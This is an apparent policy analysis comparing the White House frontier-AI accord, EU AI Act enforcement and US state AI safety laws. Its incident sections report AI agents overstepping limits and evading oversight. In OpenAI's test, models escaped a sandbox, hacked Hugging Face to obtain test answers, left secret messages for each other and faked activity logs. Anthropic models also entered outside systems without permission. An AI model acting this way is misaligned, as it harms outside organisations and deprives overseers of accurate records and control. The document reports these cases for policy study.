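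The six AI companies could copy this fairly easily by paying into one fund and letting someone else assign the auditors, without giving anyone power over their models. The repeated measurements would be harder to copy, because a second auditor can put a probe in the same chimney, but there is no agreed instrument for measuring whether a model is safe.

Under the third commitment, an auditor checks whether a company's controls operate as the company intended. Even an honest auditor can therefore pass controls that the company designed to do too little. Sinking levees in New Orleans passed their inspections for a similar reason.

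The accord also does not require a company to show the auditor's report to its rivals, the government or the public. This is a serious weakness if the companies face an assurance problem, because a good report that only Google's directors read would give OpenAI no evidence that Google is being careful. INPO's members, by contrast, see one another's scores, and the players who learned to cooperate in the laboratory saw one another's choices.

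### What follows a breach

Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the companies for policing themselves. The accord contains no penalties, and Duball reported in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the administration had announced no way of enforcing it.

The administration has since taken a somewhat firmer tone. The task force took its first "action" after a model that Anthropic was testing submitted visa applications, according to a State Department spokesman (Gold 2026, *Trump AI directive sparks questions*). By mid-October it was telling developers to report incidents and warning that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). The threat came with no schedule of penalties, and it could backfire. If the government acts only on incidents it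 hears about, a company that keeps quiet may do better than one that reports.

The task force may yet recommend something more definite. It has asked the president's science advisers to evaluate AI risks in three areas, including "model control and accountability" (Gold, 2026, *White House's AI task force gets to work*). Its 120-day window began in mid-October and ends around mid-February 2027, two weeks after the companies' minimum standards are due.

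Other parts of the law could punish some failures. OpenAI faces a class-action lawsuit over its system's hack of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic warned investors in its share-offering prospectus that it might face large and unpredictable legal claims. The Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive their customers, which might cover a broken safety promise. But Duball notes that Trump left the commission out when he named the agencies that would deal with misuse. California can fine large developers for violating their own published frameworks.

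Lawsuits come after the damage, and the damage from a catastrophe could easily exceed what any company can pay. They also punish harm, but a company can break the accord for years without harming anybody. By contrast, the Dutch dike boards penalised an owner as soon as his stretch of dike failed inspection, whether or not the river had risen.

### Showing models to the government first

Under an order that Trump signed earlier in 2026, developers can also voluntarily give national security agencies early access to the models that are best at hacking and other cyber tasks, with a 30-day review window before public release. Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) reports that the order gives the government no authority to approve or block a release.

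Of the four tasks, this adds some central inspection but no central standard or penalty. It could still be useful, because an agency that knows what a model can do has time to warn hospitals or power companies and to repair weaknesses in its own systems. A company might also be reluctant to release a model against the clear advice of an agency that buys its products. INPO's private opinion of Peach Bottom had much more effect once it reached a regulator, although that regulator could close the plant.

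A review before release also comes too late to stop a careless developer from causing harm during testing. Mascellino reports four cases in which Anthropic's Claude models reached the internet from test environments and got into other organisations' systems without permission. Meta and OpenAI have also disclosed incidents during testing. The accord does better here because its first commitment covers training as well as deployment.

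### What voluntary action is good for

The accord went from a dinner conversation to six signatures in about a week, while Congress is at an impasse over AI. Johnson told reporters that an earlier House report on AI had become obsolete because the technology had moved on and agreement was so hard to reach. When the danger changes every few months, making a rough promise this autumn may be more useful than waiting two years for a careful law.

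Companies can also act quickly on their own problems. The day before the accord, OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model because of safety concerns. No regulator would have known enough to order this as quickly. Developers have the newest models and most of the people who understand them, so an agency that wrote detailed rules without the developers' help would probably get many of the rules wrong.

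Voluntary rules also leave room to learn. When one company publishes detailed thresholds or lets in an outside evaluator, others find it harder to insist that doing so is impractical. Separate frameworks are also less likely to all contain the same mistake, which was a danger on the Mississippi when one commission applied one theory to the whole river. Londono (2026), writing for the libertarian Cato Institute in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, describes the accord as a path towards a self-regulatory standard and "in many ways a positive step", though he thinks it leaves other questions open. According to the accord's text, it may make sense to turn the four steps into law over time. European and American lawmakers have already built on the companies' earlier frameworks.

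The objections are mostly about incentives. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, told Rugaber and colleagues that he was sceptical of relying so heavily on self-policing, since incidents will do more harm as models improve. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center thought only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers would reduce the risks, because the American people bear the consequences of unsafe decisions.

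Some evidence from inside the companies supports the sceptics. Duball cites a *New York Times* report that OpenAI ignored staff concerns about its models' cybersecurity for months before the Hugging Face incident, while executives pressed for faster testing. An internal team of the kind the accord requires might have raised the same concerns, but it would have helped only if it could delay a test that a senior executive wanted. The second commitment uses the word "empower" without specifying how much power the team should have, so each company can decide for itself.

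Speed is also less of an advantage if no binding rule follows the voluntary one. Trump continues to oppose federal legislation and promised on the day of the signing that he would never stifle the technology. Congress could then treat the accord as a reason to do nothing. Responsible Care went more than a decade without compulsory outside checks, and its members cleaned up no faster than other firms. Setting a date for the January minimums to become compulsory unless Congress chose otherwise would answer much of this objection, but nobody has done so.

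### The antitrust limit

Companies that want a common standard still have to be careful how they agree on it, because American antitrust law forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts generally accept technical standards that competitors write together, if the standard has real benefits and the companies don't use it to exclude rivals. Courts are much more hostile to agreements on prices or output.

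A shared test for dangerous biological knowledge looks like a technical standard, but an agreement not to train a larger model for six months looks more like a limit on production, which may violate antitrust law even if the motive is good. In 1978 an association of engineers told the Supreme Court that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from unsafe buildings. The Court refused to consider whether competition was dangerous in engineering, because exceptions for hazardous goods and services would amount to repealing the law. Engineers who thought it was dangerous would have to persuade Congress to change the law.

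The accord doesn't limit speed, although in Gan's model most of the benefit comes from slowing down together. Antitrust law may be one reason for this, but the White House's enthusiasm for AI is probably a larger one. Antitrust law also restricts the penalty that worked best in the laboratory, which was dropping careless partners. If five AI companies jointly refused to deal with a sixth, the sixth could sue them for organising a boycott. A president's signature on the accord doesn't change this, since only Congress can grant an exemption.

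On 18 September 2026, eleven days before the accord, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, according to the Associated Press in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*. They alleged that the companies' leaders had in effect made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting slower development. The subscribers will have to show that an agreement existed, and similar public statements are usually weak evidence of one. But even a weak case costs money to defend and gives company lawyers a reason to keep their engineers away from joint meetings.

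Dario Amodei of Anthropic asked the government for a narrow waiver that would let companies discuss safety. Sam Altman of OpenAI replied that safety work did not need to wait for one. Both could be right, because publishing a test or sharing information about a security flaw carries much less legal risk than agreeing on a pause.

In November, the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, published the views of antitrust specialists in *AI & Antitrust*. Most of those who answered opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. An exemption could give the largest companies cover to raise prices or to write safety rules that smaller competitors cannot afford to follow. Through guidance, regulators could tell companies in advance which kinds of meeting the government would leave alone, though private customers could still sue. Guidance would probably be enough protection for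 a common test, but companies that wanted to slow down together would still need Congress to act.

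## The European Union: one regulator and a code that companies may sign

In the European Union, the law sets AI developers' safety duties and one regulator enforces them, so developers don't have to negotiate those duties among themselves. The EU passed the AI Act in 2024, and its rules for the most capable models have applied since August 2025. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission, the EU's executive, has also been able to punish developers who break those rules. It acts through its AI Office, which has "sole authority" to enforce them, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026). For models offered in Europe, this is the closest thing yet to a central authority over frontier developers.

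National regulators enforce much of the rest of the Act. The Act treats these models differently to make the best use of expertise at EU level, according to *Recital 162* in the European Commission's online edition. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, gives more even enforcement as another reason. National authorities in 27 countries enforce the EU's privacy law, and critics have accused some of them of applying it inconsistently and with too few staff.

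### Which models count

The Act puts some duties on every developer of a general-purpose model (one that can do many different tasks), mostly concerning documentation and copyright. Heavier duties apply if a model poses "systemic risk", which covers large-scale harms such as cyberattacks, loss of control and help with biological weapons.

Under *Article 51*, in the European Commission's text, a model falls into this group if it has "high impact capabilities". The law presumes that it does if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, which are single steps of arithmetic. A common way to estimate the number is

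C ≈ 6ND,

where N is the number of parameters in the model and D is the number of tokens (roughly, word fragments) in its training data. A model with 200 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens of data takes about 1.2 × 10^25 operations, so the heavier duties apply. With 150 billion parameters and the same data, the figure is 0.9 × 10^25, just below the line.

The amount of computation is easy to measure but only loosely related to danger. A developer whose model is above the threshold can therefore argue that the model is harmless, but must base this argument on what the model can do, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025). The Commission can also add a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after a warning from its panel of scientists. It must change the threshold when better algorithms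 or hardware make the old figure misleading.

### What developers must do

A developer has two weeks to tell the Commission once it knows that a model will cross the line. It then has four further duties under artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*:

1. test the model by up-to-date methods, including deliberate attempts to make it misbehave;
2. assess and reduce systemic risks, including those that come from developing the model;
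3. report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay;
4. protect the model and the computers it runs on from theft and attack.

The Act doesn't set a maximum acceptable risk, such as the Dutch limit on a resident's yearly chance of dying in a flood. Two developers can therefore both "assess and reduce" a risk and end up with very different levels of it.

### What the AI Office can do

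The AI Office usually starts by talking to developers. In *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the Commission calls technical discussions its "first tool of choice" and says it may use formal powers if these are not enough.

The AI Office's mildest formal power is to demand documents and information. If the answers are inadequate, it can evaluate the model itself. The European Commission's *Article 92* allows it to appoint independent experts for this and to request access to the model, including its source code.

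The Commission can tell a developer to reduce a risk only if an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern". It can also have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled from the European market. The European Commission's *Article 93* describes all these measures as requests, but a developer that ignores one can be fined.

The ceiling for fines on developers of general-purpose models appears in the European Commission's *Article 101*. If T is a company's worldwide turnover in the previous year, the largest possible fine is

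F = max(0.03 × T, €15 million).

The €15 million figure sets the ceiling only for companies with a turnover below €500 million. Christoph calculates that the ceiling for Alphabet, Google's parent, would exceed €9 billion. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must show the developer its preliminary findings and hear its reply. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

A fine of €9 billion, at 3 per cent of a year's turnover, is about eleven days' revenue. If a company could release a leading model two months early by skipping its tests, with an even chance of getting caught, the expected fine would be less than six days' revenue. The early release might well be worth more. Losing the European market would cost far more, so the power to withdraw a model is probably the stronger deterrent, if companies believe the Commission would use it.

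### What the code adds

The Act's duties are broad, and a developer could reasonably ask what counts as enough testing. The Code of Practice, published on 10 July 2025, is meant to answer such questions. Thirteen independent experts, including Yoshua Bengio, led the drafting, and more than a thousand people and organisations contributed, including the AI companies. So the companies could argue over the text but did not make the final decisions about it.

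The code has three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety chapter matters only to the few developers whose models pose systemic risk. A developer that signs it must write a safety framework and examine at least four dangers:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons;
- loss of control;
- cyberattacks;
- harmful manipulation of people.

For each danger, the developer defines measurable levels of risk, decides which levels it would accept, and explains why. If a model's risk is unacceptable, the developer must reduce it before going ahead. It also sends the AI Office a report on the model before release. Outside evaluators must also test the model, unless it is similar to one already shown to be safe or the developer has looked for a qualified evaluator without finding one. The developer must report incidents by set deadlines, such as five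 days for a serious security breach and two for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure.

Much of this resembles what companies promised in Seoul in 2024. The main difference is that a regulator now receives the documents and can ask what they are based on.

Signing is voluntary. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a signatory can show that it complies with the Act by following the code, which reduces its paperwork and gives it more legal certainty. But following the code is not conclusive proof of compliance, and the AI Office can still find that a signatory has broken the law.

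### Who signed

In September 2026, the Commission listed 21 companies that had signed the whole code. Most of them are too small to need the safety chapter.

| What they signed | Companies |
|---|---|
| All three chapters | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and 13 others |
| The safety chapter only | xAI |
| None | Meta, Nvidia, and the Chinese developers Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek, among others |

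Three of the six companies that signed the White House accord also signed the whole European code, and a fourth signed only the part about safety. The other two, Meta and Nvidia, did not sign the code.

Meta refused to sign in July 2025, saying the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. xAI supported the safety chapter but thought the rest would harm innovation, and objected especially to the copyright rules. Google signed but warned that the rules could slow Europe down and expose trade secrets. More than 40 European companies, including Mistral AI, had asked the EU that month to pause important parts of the Act for two years. The American government accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign, according to *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025).

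The Commission answered that the companies had helped write the code. Its technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, called it "co-designed by AI stakeholders" and "aligned with their needs", as quoted in IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general purpose AI code of practice*. That may not reassure critics who worry about industry influence.

### A signatory and a refuser under the same duty

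A company that refuses to sign the code must still meet all of the Act's duties. Under Article 55, it must show "alternative adequate means of compliance", and the Commission judges whether they are adequate.

Suppose developers A and B each train a model above the threshold, but only A has signed the safety chapter. Both must still find out whether their models could help someone make a biological weapon, and reduce that risk.

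Company A follows the code. It compares the model with the risk levels in its own framework, brings in an outside evaluator, adds filters and sends the AI Office its report before release. The office knows what the report should contain, so it can start with the weak points.

B can use other methods, but it has to explain them from the beginning. It might compare its measures with the code's line by line and justify each gap. Christoph notes that the Commission has told companies like B to expect more requests for more detailed information. Even with an excellent safety programme, B may spend more on lawyers than A does.

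If neither company does anything about the danger, both have broken the same law and face the same maximum fine. The company that signed the code may pay somewhat less, because the Commission has to take its commitments into account when setting the fine. xAI has signed the code's safety chapter but not its copyright and transparency chapters.

The arrangement pressures companies to sign without forcing them to. That pressure works only if the AI Office actually gives closer scrutiny to companies that refuse, which takes staff.

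### One regulator, several thresholds

Each signatory sets its own limits on acceptable risk, so companies under one regulator can still follow different standards. Suppose three developers measure how much a model improves a beginner's chance of making a dangerous pathogen. The first will not release a model that more than doubles the chance, while the second sets its limit at three times and the third at four. Each then trains a model that multiplies the chance by 2.5. The first developer has to add safeguards before release, but the other two can release their models as they are. All three have followed their frameworks, and anyone who wants to make the pathogen can use the second or third model.

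The AI Office could address this because it can read all three frameworks in full, which rivals and outside researchers cannot. It can ask the third developer why it tolerates twice as much as the first and, if the answer is poor, evaluate the model and request stronger safeguards. After several such cases, developers would learn what the office accepts, and their limits might converge. The office also chairs a joint taskforce of the companies that signed, set up to help them apply the code consistently.

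But the code does not make the limits converge, and the regulator may hesitate to overrule a developer that has given a plausible reason. The science is also too uncertain for anyone to be confident that three times is safe and four times is not. The Mississippi River Commission repeated one mistake everywhere, and keeping several limits for now avoids that.

Measured by the four tasks, the European arrangement is fairly central in two and much less so in the others:

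| Task | Who does it |
|---|---|
| Writing the standard | The law sets the duties, independent experts wrote the code, and each developer sets its own risk limits |
| Inspecting | The developers and evaluators they choose, with the AI Office able to do its own evaluations |
| Punishing | The Commission, subject to the Court of Justice |
| Paying | Developers pay for tests and safeguards, and the EU pays for its own inspectors |

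A trusted inspector could also help with the assurance problem. The Act protects the information that developers hand over, so Google can't read OpenAI's full report. Google could still be confident that OpenAI was doing its part if the AI Office had checked and was known to be strict. The office would have to earn that reputation through enforcement, and it has had only four months to do so.

### The first four months of enforcement

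The office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its new powers took effect, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI developers, found the requests more demanding than their title, "Simple request for information", suggested. Developers of systemic-risk models had to answer extra questions. Virkkunen told Euractiv, in *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, that the requests covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright.

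Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) reports that the Commission didn't send requests to some developers because it had already been in close discussions with them. That is a sensible use of a small staff, but it means the public can't tell whether all developers have faced equally hard questions.

The most serious cases arose over the summer, when an OpenAI agent hacked Hugging Face and an Anthropic model got into three outside organisations. On 11 September a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said it was time for developers to "get their house in order". He added that the Commission could recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). No one at the Commission had publicly raised the possibility of a recall over a specific incident before.

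By mid-October the Commission was investigating both companies, according to Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). Constantin (2026), in *'AI must remain under human direction'*, writes that both had voluntarily handed over documents, but the AI Office found these insufficient. The office asked whether models run in environments they can't escape, who outside the companies evaluates them, and how companies monitor their use.

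In November the Commission asked further questions about how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor, according to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. As of early December the Commission had not announced a fine or a recall in either case.

The investigation may fail because the Act exempts research, testing and development that take place before a model reaches the market. Some lawyers told reporters that this exemption covers the incidents. However, it doesn't apply to testing in real-world conditions, and Article 55 expressly mentions risks that come from a model's development. An agent that breaks into a real company is certainly acting outside the laboratory, but a court might doubt that an accident counts as a real-world test.

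If the lawyers are right, Europe's regulator has little power over a model at the stage when this summer's escapes happened. The voluntary White House accord covers that stage, but nobody can enforce it.

### Staff and expertise

Virkkunen told a member of the European Parliament that in June 2026 the AI Office had more than 140 staff, including over 40 in its AI safety unit. Pisonero Hernández said in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* that most of the unit's staff had technical backgrounds. A month later, Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the evaluation unit had 36 people. By either count, a few dozen people have to check the work of companies that employ thousands.

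They have some outside help. The Commission has appointed an Oxford computer scientist, Alessandro Abate, as lead scientific adviser, and its *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) describes a panel of 60 independent experts. On 9 October the panel held a special meeting on loss-of-control incidents. Employees of AI companies can also report violations through a secure channel, which could reveal problems that inspectors would not find from documents.

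The EU has been slower to get access to the models. Anthropic had offered the EU's cybersecurity agency access to its Mythos model by June. The EU obtained access to the company's most powerful model three months later, according to Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (2026). The AI Office could not compel access before August. An evaluation that starts after such a delay may cover a model that its developer is about to replace.

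Pour Demain, a think tank that wants strict enforcement, has recommended that at least 160 staff supervise general-purpose models by 2030. In November it joined two other groups and several researchers, including Stuart Russell, in an open letter to EU leaders. They argued that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves, and that the EU should be able to verify claims about computing power and test results. The criticism is fair, because the AI Office has so far mostly sent questions, whereas INPO could send a team to watch people work in a control room.

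### Amendments and missing standards

The EU amended the Act in 2026 through a package called the Digital Omnibus. It postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants, from August 2026 to December 2027, and for high-risk systems built into regulated products until August 2028. It did not change when enforcement begins for general-purpose models, so the companies that had asked for a broad pause got only part of what they wanted.

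The Omnibus also made the AI Office responsible for supervising many products that a developer builds on its own model, as well as AI systems inside very large online platforms and search engines. This makes enforcement more centralized, but the same small office now has more companies and more kinds of harm to watch.

The delay was partly because technical standards were not ready. Two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, are turning the Act's requirements for high-risk systems into detailed standards, but they fell well behind schedule. Once the EU formally recognises a standard, a company that follows it is legally presumed to comply with the duties it covers. No recognised standard appears to exist yet for the systemic risks of frontier models, so the code fills that gap.

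A formal standard could eventually specify how to measure a danger and how much of it is acceptable, which the code leaves to each developer. But the committees that write European standards rely heavily on experts from industry, and the large AI companies can afford to send the most. Those companies would then have considerable influence over the limits that the AI Office enforces.

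## The United States: several state laws and no federal regulator

The United States has no equivalent of the European AI Office. Congress has not passed a general law on AI safety, so the binding rules for frontier developers come from the states. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (the RAISE Act) and Illinois's SB 315 follow in January 2027. Each state on the Mississippi looked after its own stretch of levee and could do nothing about its neighbour's, but California, New York and Illinois all regulate the same few companies. A strict law in one of them could therefore protect people in the others.

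### Three laws with much the same text

SB 53 applies to developers that use more than 10^26 operations to train a model, ten times the European threshold. By the 6ND estimate, a trillion-parameter model would need about 17 trillion tokens of training data to exceed 10^26 operations, though later fine-tuning also counts towards the total. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) shows that the law puts most of the duties on "large" frontier developers, which together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

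A large developer must publish a safety framework covering ten matters, such as how it identifies dangerous capabilities, protects its model weights and manages the risks of using its own models internally. When it releases a new model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments. It must also send the state a summary of the risks from internal use, normally every three months.

New York amended its act in March 2026 to bring it closer to California's, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains, and Illinois borrowed heavily from both. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) gives the New York revenue threshold and fine in this comparison:

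| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, but frameworks and audits from January 2028 |
| Main duties apply to | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | The same | The same |
| What they must publish | Safety framework, report on each new model | Safety framework, report on each new model | The same, plus audit results |
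| Incident reports | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Within 72 hours | Required |
| Outside audit | Not required | Not required | Every year |
| Enforcement | The Attorney General can seek up to $1 million per violation | A new state office and the Attorney General, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation | Fines, with separate limits for first and later violations |

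New York's new office will sit inside the state's financial regulator and be able to make rules, according to Pozza, Scott and White in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Charges on large developers will fund the state's oversight. California has no comparable office. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that California will have to rely on media reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions to find out who is breaking the law.

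The fines are also small. A company with $50 billion in annual revenue earns $1 million in about eleven minutes. Under the European formula, the same company could face a fine of $1.5 billion.

The revenue test also leaves a gap. A start-up with billions from investors but little revenue could train a frontier model in California without having to write a safety framework, unless it belonged to a larger group. It would still have to report critical safety incidents and publish basic facts about its models. Lawmakers had a decent reason to spare small companies the paperwork, but revenue is a poor measure of how dangerous a model is.

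### Enforcing a company's own promise

SB 53 requires large developers to describe their approach to catastrophic risk and to follow it. The law does not specify how much risk is too much.

In the European example, developers set different limits on how much a model may improve a beginner's chance of making a dangerous pathogen. If one developer sets its limit at double the chance and another at triple, and both release models without extra safeguards that multiply the chance by 2.5, only the first has broken California law. Its lawyers may well suggest a higher limit next time.

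The law makes that a little harder by requiring a developer that materially changes its framework to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. But no official has to approve the change, and a bad justification carries no penalty of its own unless it is misleading. Senator Scott Wiener's office argued that his bill would turn voluntary commitments into law and so create "a level playing field". Every large developer must now publish a framework, but the levels of protection they promise can still differ as much as before.

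Even so, a promise that a state can enforce gives rivals more assurance than one that a company can quietly drop, especially if the promise is precise.

In February 2026 a watchdog group made the first public accusation under SB 53, alleging that OpenAI had violated the law when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI disputed this and said its safety report had clarified ambiguous wording in its framework. The Attorney General's office would not say whether it was investigating. If a company can decide afterwards what an ambiguous promise meant, the promise gives its rivals very little assurance.

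Illinois's yearly audits should make broken promises easier to find. But according to the law firm Freeman Mathis & Gary, the audits are meant to verify that a developer complies with its own safety framework, so they have the same limit as the audits under the White House accord.

### One hack, several deadlines

The Hugging Face hack in July 2026 was the first serious test of the reporting rules. OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack and had switched off the filters that normally stop them from doing so. It confined the models to a sandbox, a computing environment without ordinary internet access. They found a previously unknown flaw in the one service that could fetch software from outside, worked their way to a machine with internet access, and broke into Hugging Face to get the answers to the hacking test. Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July, and OpenAI said on 21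 July that its models were responsible.

If the New York law had already been in force and OpenAI had discovered a reportable incident on 21 July, the latest discovery date it could plausibly claim, its report to New York would have been due on 24 July and its report to California on 5 August. If the hack had put someone in imminent danger of death or serious injury, California would have required OpenAI to tell an appropriate authority by 22 July.

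But probably none of these deadlines would have applied. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, point out that all three state laws define a "critical safety incident" identically. Three of the four kinds of incident require actual harm, such as a death or a physical injury. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls, but only if the deception occurs outside a test designed to provoke it and shows that the risk of catastrophe has materially increased.

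California decided that the hack "did not meet the threshold", Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services told a hearing on 10 August (Mission Local, 2026). KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* attributes this partly to an exclusion for safety evaluations. But the law excludes only a test designed to elicit "this behavior", meaning the deception, and OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking.

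Evidence that came out after the hearing strengthens the case that OpenAI's agents were deceptive. In late August, outside investigators reported that the agents had left secret messages for one another and faked parts of their activity logs. About 1,200 agents found the message board, and 700 joined the attack. Arnold and Llerena wrote in July, when nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. They thought the last condition, materially increased catastrophic risk, was the hardest to meet, and the later evidence does not settle whether it was met.

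The state may need a detailed report to find out whether an incident was serious enough to require a report. But a required report only has to give the date, the reason the incident qualifies, a short description and whether the model was in internal use. California keeps these reports out of its public records and, from January 2027, will publish only an anonymised summary each year, from which a rival would learn very little.

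OpenAI later asked California to toughen the law, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill whose text Representative Trahan's office (2026) published in July, would cover more incidents. Three of its four definitions of an incident require no actual harm, and developers would have 72 hours to report.

### Whether the strictest state sets the standard

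Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three states have in effect created a national standard, because developers offer the same models everywhere. Suppose r_j is how strict state j's law is on some point. A developer that serves every state must then meet

R = max(r_j),

the strictest rule among them. This reverses the weakest-link rule. If New York wants a report in three days and California in fifteen, a developer serving both has to be ready in three.

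One state's inspections can also help other states enforce their laws. A developer is unlikely to keep a separate safety framework for Illinois, so a yearly audit there will check mostly the same promises that California enforces. If the auditor finds a breach, California's Attorney General could use the published results to seek a fine.

But even the strictest state law sets no limit on acceptable risk. And because all three states copied one definition of a critical safety incident, a developer can report to three governments and still have no duty to tell any of them about an escape like the one in July. The shared definition made compliance cheaper, but it left the same gap in all three laws. New York's new office may be able to correct some of this through its rules. If it does, developers will probably have to follow the correction everywhere.

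None of the laws limits how fast companies may develop more powerful models either. In September the main sponsors of all three laws called on the companies to make an independently verified agreement to slow down until safety research caught up (Senator Scott Wiener's office, *Lawmakers Behind State AI Safety Laws Call For Industry-Wide AI Safety Pact*). Even the people who wrote the strongest state laws had to ask for a voluntary agreement.

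A strict rule also has to deter companies from breaking it. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the California Assembly's privacy committee, said in August that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53. Neither the February accusation nor the hack appears to have led to a fine under the law. Attorney General Rob Bonta is investigating the hack and may have more success using other laws. Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026) notes that OpenAI made binding security commitments to him in 2025, when he cleared its corporate restructuring. Florida has no frontier AI law of this kind, but it has gone further than California. It has asked a court to stop OpenAI from developing new models without independent safeguards, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues' *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026).

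### A federal minimum or a federal ceiling

People who want "one federal rule" can mean very different things. A federal minimum would apply everywhere but let states demand more. A federal ceiling would stop them from demanding more. Suppose Congress gave developers seven days to report an incident:

| | Deadline in California | Deadline in New York | First report due from a developer serving both |
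|---|---|---|---|
| State laws only | 15 days | 3 days | 3 days |
| Federal minimum | 7 days | 3 days | 3 days |
| Federal ceiling | 7 days | 7 days | 7 days |
| State laws overridden, no federal rule | None | None | None |

In 2025, supporters of a federal override proposed a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI. Dario Amodei of Anthropic called the ban "too blunt", as Biometric Update reports, and urged Congress to make developers disclose how they test their models. The Senate rejected the ban 99 to 1. That December, President Trump issued an executive order threatening to withhold federal money from states with AI laws he objected to. The order can put pressure on states, but it can't repeal their laws.

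The White House argues that conflicting state laws would hold back American innovation in a race with other countries. Senator Ted Cruz of Texas also warns of a chaotic patchwork. Collin McCune of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz told Fortune (2025) that start-ups could face "a patchwork of 50 compliance regimes" that they lacked the resources to navigate.

This worry looks overstated for SB 53 and its two successors, because their main duties start at $500 million in revenue and their texts are very similar. The worry would be stronger if more states passed conflicting laws, for instance if one required a developer to publish test details that another required it to keep secret. The developer could not then satisfy both by following the stricter law, and the formula above would no longer work.

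States also have ways to reduce duplication without an override. Under SB 53, California can let a developer meet its incident-reporting duty by following an equivalent or stricter federal rule. New York's office will also be able to approve federal alternatives, according to Davis Polk.

The senators behind the GUARDRAILS Act, which would block Trump's order, accept that Congress has a responsibility to regulate AI but say it should not punish states for acting in the meantime (statement quoted in Maui Now). Their argument is hard to rebut while Congress has not passed a law regulating AI.

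National security is a better argument for federal authority than the cost of paperwork. Arnold and Llerena observe that states often lack the resources and expertise to deal with such threats. A federal inspector could use secret intelligence about who is trying to steal a model, which state officials would rarely see. Representative Ro Khanna of California, who opposed an earlier and stricter state bill, still thinks regulation belongs at the federal level and wants a national AI safety institute to do it.

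A federal minimum would keep most of that advantage and let states fix gaps that Congress had missed. A federal ceiling makes more sense if the federal rule is demanding and somebody keeps it up to date. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* finds that the rules on frameworks in the Great American AI Act, a 2026 House draft, closely track the state laws. Rules like these would change little for a developer that already complied with SB 53 if they were a minimum, but as a ceiling they could stop any state from requiring more.

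### What happened in the Senate

In September 2026 Senate negotiators were working on a draft bill that would give AI companies a legal duty of care, let the federal government block unsafe models and override state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). States would have lost some of their power, but the country would have gained a regulator able to stop a release, which no state law provides for. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reports that the talks had stalled by 29 September.

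On the day of the White House accord, Senator Mark Warner of Virginia asked the Senate to pass his Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act, which would mandate safety reviews. He sought unanimous consent, which a single senator can block. Cruz objected, according to Warner's office (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*). In mid-September, the Senate had blocked a similar attempt by John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, to advance a bill for an AI "kill switch". Neither bill got an ordinary vote, so it is unclear how a majority would have voted.

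An earlier Warner bill, from July, would have let the National Security Agency inspect frontier models without giving it control over them. Developers would have had to give the agency access to a model at least 21 days before release. But the law firm King & Spalding notes that the agency could not have required them to fix anything or wait for approval.

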